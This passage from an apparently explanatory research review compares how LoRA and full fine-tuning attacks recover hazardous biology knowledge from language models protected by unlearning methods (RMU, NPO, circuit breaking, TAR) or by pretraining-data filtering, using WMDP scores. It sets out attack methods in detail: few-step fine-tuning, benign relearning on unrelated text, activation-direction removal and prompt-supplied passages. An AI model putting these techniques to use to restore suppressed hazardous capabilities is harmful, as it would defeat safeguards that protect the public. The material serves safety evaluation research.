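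| Unlearning method | Training used to unlearn | WMDP biology, before attack (%) | WMDP biology, best attack (%) | MT-Bench, before attack (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70 | 71 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | LoRA | 25 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | Full | 26 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | Full | 32 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | Full | 29 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | LoRA | 24 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RR | LoRA | 26 | 66 | 7.6 |
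| TAR | Full | 28 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | Full | 31 | 64 | 7.8 |

With every method except TAR, the best attack restored at least 70% of the original model's advantage over guessing. TAR resisted the attacks, but its MT-Bench score shows that the model could barely write a useful answer. Prompts alone were far less effective than tampering. The best prompt attack raised the RR model's score from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

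The fine-tuning attacks were also very short. Che and colleagues report a maximum of 16 steps, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. In the most striking case, a single step of full fine-tuning on 64 general biology texts raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, which is over 300 more correct answers on a test of 1,273 questions. One step on text chosen to exclude hazardous material could hardly have taught a model that many facts, so most of them must have survived the unlearning.

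These experiments are less informative about which kind of fine-tuning works better. Only one pair of LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks used the same hazardous text, batch size and number of steps, and LoRA's learning rate in that pair was five times as high. No experiment tested a one-step LoRA attack, which would probably have done much less than one step of full fine-tuning because LoRA's B matrix starts at zero.

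LoRA and full fine-tuning didn't succeed to the same degree on the same models. Che and colleagues grouped attacks by how similar their results were across 65 models, and found that the results of LoRA and full fine-tuning were less alike than those of prompt attacks and attacks on internal activity. A tester who has tried only one of the two fine-tuning methods on an unlearned model therefore can't assume the other would give the same result. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

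RR, also called circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity on hazardous text so that it no longer resembles the original activity. There is a reason to expect LoRA to do well against RR: Che and colleagues trained RR as a rank-16 adapter, so another rank-16 adapter on the same matrices could cancel it exactly. Their LoRA attacks also used rank 16, though training may have found a different solution.

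### Recovery from a few unrelated examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used only LoRA for their fine-tuning attacks. Their model was Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP biology before any protection. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO), with ordinary safety training on the same subjects. NPO makes the model less likely to produce the hazardous answers it sees in training. For the safety training, they used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the model refuse questions on those subjects.

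The table shows WMDP biology accuracy in percent. To detect knowledge that a refusal could hide, the researchers scored whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| LoRA, 5 hazardous texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| LoRA, 10 general biology texts | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Directions removed, no training | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

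Fine-tuning on ten texts without the hazardous material almost completely reversed RMU, and fine-tuning on 1,000 such texts fully restored the score for all three methods. The attack with ten texts lowered the MMLU score by less than two points.

The last row is even stronger evidence that the knowledge survived. In that attack, Łucki and colleagues left the weights unchanged and removed one direction from the model's activations at each layer, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusals. This attack adds no knowledge, yet the RMU model scored as well as it had before unlearning. RMU had therefore only made the knowledge hard to reach.

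NPO is a less clear case. It resisted nearly every attack better than the other two methods did, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it unlearns more deeply. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point. Still, fine-tuning on 1,000 general biology texts undid NPO as well.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of attack "benign relearning". In one experiment, training an unlearned model on public medical articles led it to produce harmful knowledge about bioweapons. In another, training a model on general, encyclopedia-style descriptions of the Harry Potter books led it to reproduce passages word for word. The second result is particularly hard to explain as new learning, because a general description of a novel doesn't contain most of its text.

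Seemingly unrelated data may resemble the hidden knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) presents evidence that a shared topic plays only a limited role in benign relearning and that shared sentence structure matters more. Varying the structure of the text used for unlearning made benign relearning less effective and unlearning faster. This could help a developer whose users fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. But this result doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed from the weights, since an attacker can still train on the hazardous subject itself.

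### Telling recovery from fresh learning

When an attacked model answers a hazardous question correctly, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answer from the attack data. Researchers can tell which happened in two ways, and ideally they would use both.

One test is to run the same attack on a comparison model that never had the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues describe ideal unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one trained without the target data. If the unlearned model regains the knowledge much faster than the comparison model acquires it, the unlearning fell short of that ideal.

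Researchers can also test facts that are absent from the attack data by dividing the facts into two groups at random, training on one and testing on the other. According to Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger (2024) did something close to this with RMU and two other unlearning methods. Training on some of the unlearned information brought back other information that wasn't directly related to it.

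The facts must be independent for this to work. If the attack data give a country's capital, for example, the model may correctly guess where its parliament meets. The score can also rise because the model gets used to the test format. A model that never had the knowledge helps to measure both effects, as these invented scores show:

| Model | Facts in the attack data, before and after | Facts left out, before and after |
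|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 25% → 70% | 25% → 60% |
| Never had the knowledge | 25% → 55% | 25% → 30% |

On the facts left out of the attack data, the ignorant model gained 5 points, which must come from better guessing or from related facts. The unlearned model gained 35 points on the same facts, so about 30 of those points reflect recovered knowledge. On the facts in the attack data, the ignorant model gained 30 points, which shows how much a model could learn from scratch during the training.

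A model that never learned the knowledge is hard to obtain. It should match the unlearned model in everything except the missing knowledge, which usually means pretraining a second model.

### Models that never saw the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the original text and the others on versions from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

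They filtered the text in up to two stages. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on hazardous subjects, and the researchers kept 6,178 of the terms as a blocklist. The "strong" filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the final 50 billion it removed such a document only if a trained classifier also judged it hazardous. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

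Many of WMDP's biology questions can be answered without reading them. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all chose the right answer to 405 of the questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 from their multiple-choice test, leaving 868. They also built a test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together. They measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjust for length, and count the highest as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

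The table shows the scores before any attack, in percent. General ability is the average of four tests.

| Model | Options shown together | Options scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

On the test with separate options, filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing, with little or no loss of general ability. When the options were shown together, the models still scored 9 or 10 points above that level. They may have used remaining shortcuts or reasoned from ordinary biology.

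The researchers also checked that the filtered models weren't just bad at multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 100,000 harmless multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on WMDP, so the difference between them remained.

### Ten thousand steps of training

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the WMDP collection of 24,453 papers about hazardous biology. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest earlier attack in their comparison of similar studies had 3,000 steps, and the biology attack by Hu, Fu and colleagues had eight steps.

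The filtered models resisted this training throughout. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over unlearning-type defences, including circuit breaking, which they had applied to the unfiltered model.

The clearest evidence on recovery comes from a second attack, in which the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text almost unrelated to biological threats. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its score, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since these models share an architecture and most of their training text, this is close to the comparison with an ignorant model described above. The models couldn't have learned the answers from the attack text, so the one with circuit breaking must have recovered them.

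The strong filter removed 8.4% of roughly 410 million pretraining documents, and many of those were probably harmless. The filtered models may therefore lack background knowledge that would help them learn from specialist papers. That could explain part of their slow progress under the direct attack, but it can't explain the result with Wikipedia text.

Filtering training data seems to work only for withholding knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested smaller models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on text with toxic and harmful content removed. Fine-tuning these models to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than fine-tuning models trained on unfiltered text.

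An attacker can also supply the facts without training the model on them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage. An attacker with the right documents may therefore need only the kind of retraining that LoRA does well, even with a filtered model. The benefit is limited, because the attacker could simply read the documents.

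Ten thousand steps isn't a large barrier. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They think good training data would be the main obstacle, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. An attacker needs that data with either method, and for a model of this size, LoRA's savings in computing would be minor compared with the cost of the data.

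### What multiple-choice scores leave out

These recovery figures all come from multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can recognise an answer rather than produce one. The difference can be large. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, but 46% when the researchers scored the options separately.

Some attacks may raise a model's test scores without giving it the missing knowledge. Disturbing the filtered models' internal activity worked surprisingly well when the answer options appeared together but failed when the researchers scored each option separately. They suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

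A model can score well on WMDP without giving the fluent, correct answers an attacker would need. RMU makes a model produce gibberish on hazardous subjects. Łucki and colleagues found adversarial prompts that recovered much of the model's WMDP score without necessarily restoring its ability to hold a conversation. Other prompts did restore fluent answers, but these were often wrong and overconfident.

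The tests also leave out troubleshooting and practical laboratory skill, so LoRA and full fine-tuning could reach equal WMDP scores without restoring equally useful knowledge.

### Does the gap grow when knowledge is missing?

For unlearned models, the results fit the prediction of a small gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. After LoRA training on five hazardous texts, the RMU model was within two points of its score before unlearning, which left very little for full fine-tuning to recover. LoRA training on 1,000 general biology texts left nothing to recover for any of the three unlearning methods that Łucki and colleagues tested. With only ten texts, however, the NPO model remained 11.7 points below its original score, so full fine-tuning might have recovered more.

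The published averages for filtered models don't show whether LoRA is as effective as full fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model with two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs, then plotted the mean of all four. A 4-point rise in that mean, for example, could come from a 4-point gain with each method, or from an 8-point gain with full fine-tuning and none with LoRA.

They also give a single learning rate for all four runs, 0.00002, which is normal for full fine-tuning but about a tenth of what usually suits LoRA. The LoRA runs were therefore probably weaker than they could have been, so the average may make the filtered models look more resistant than they are. Even if the separate results showed full fine-tuning well ahead, the learning rate could be the reason.

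There are indirect grounds for expecting a real gap. The attack consisted of raw scientific text, and LoRA fell clearly behind full fine-tuning when Biderman and colleagues trained on raw text. Capacity could also matter. By the estimate from Thinking Machines, the roughly 152 million different tokens in this attack contain about 152 million bits. A rank-16 adapter on every large matrix of the model would have

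32 layers × 16 × 65,536 ≈ 34 million parameters,

where 65,536 is the total number of rows and columns in the four large matrices of each layer. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 67 million bits, less than half of the text. A rank-64 adapter could store about 268 million. An attacker doesn't need to memorise every word, so rank 16 might be enough, but this is a much tighter fit than for an attack on refusals with a few hundred examples.

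A gap would also be hard to see on these models. On the test with separate options, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing. With 1,076 questions and scores near 30%, the standard error of the difference between two attacked models is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 1,076) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points,

if we treat their answers as independent. A difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance, and 4 points is more than a third of the distance between guessing and the unfiltered model.

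A better test would attack the same filtered model with both methods, tune the learning rate for each, try several LoRA ranks and report the results separately. It would score facts in the attack data apart from facts left out of it, and repeat everything on an unlearned copy of the unfiltered model. If the prediction is right, full fine-tuning should score higher on the facts it had to teach the filtered model, and the two methods should score about the same on the left-out facts that the unlearned model recovers.
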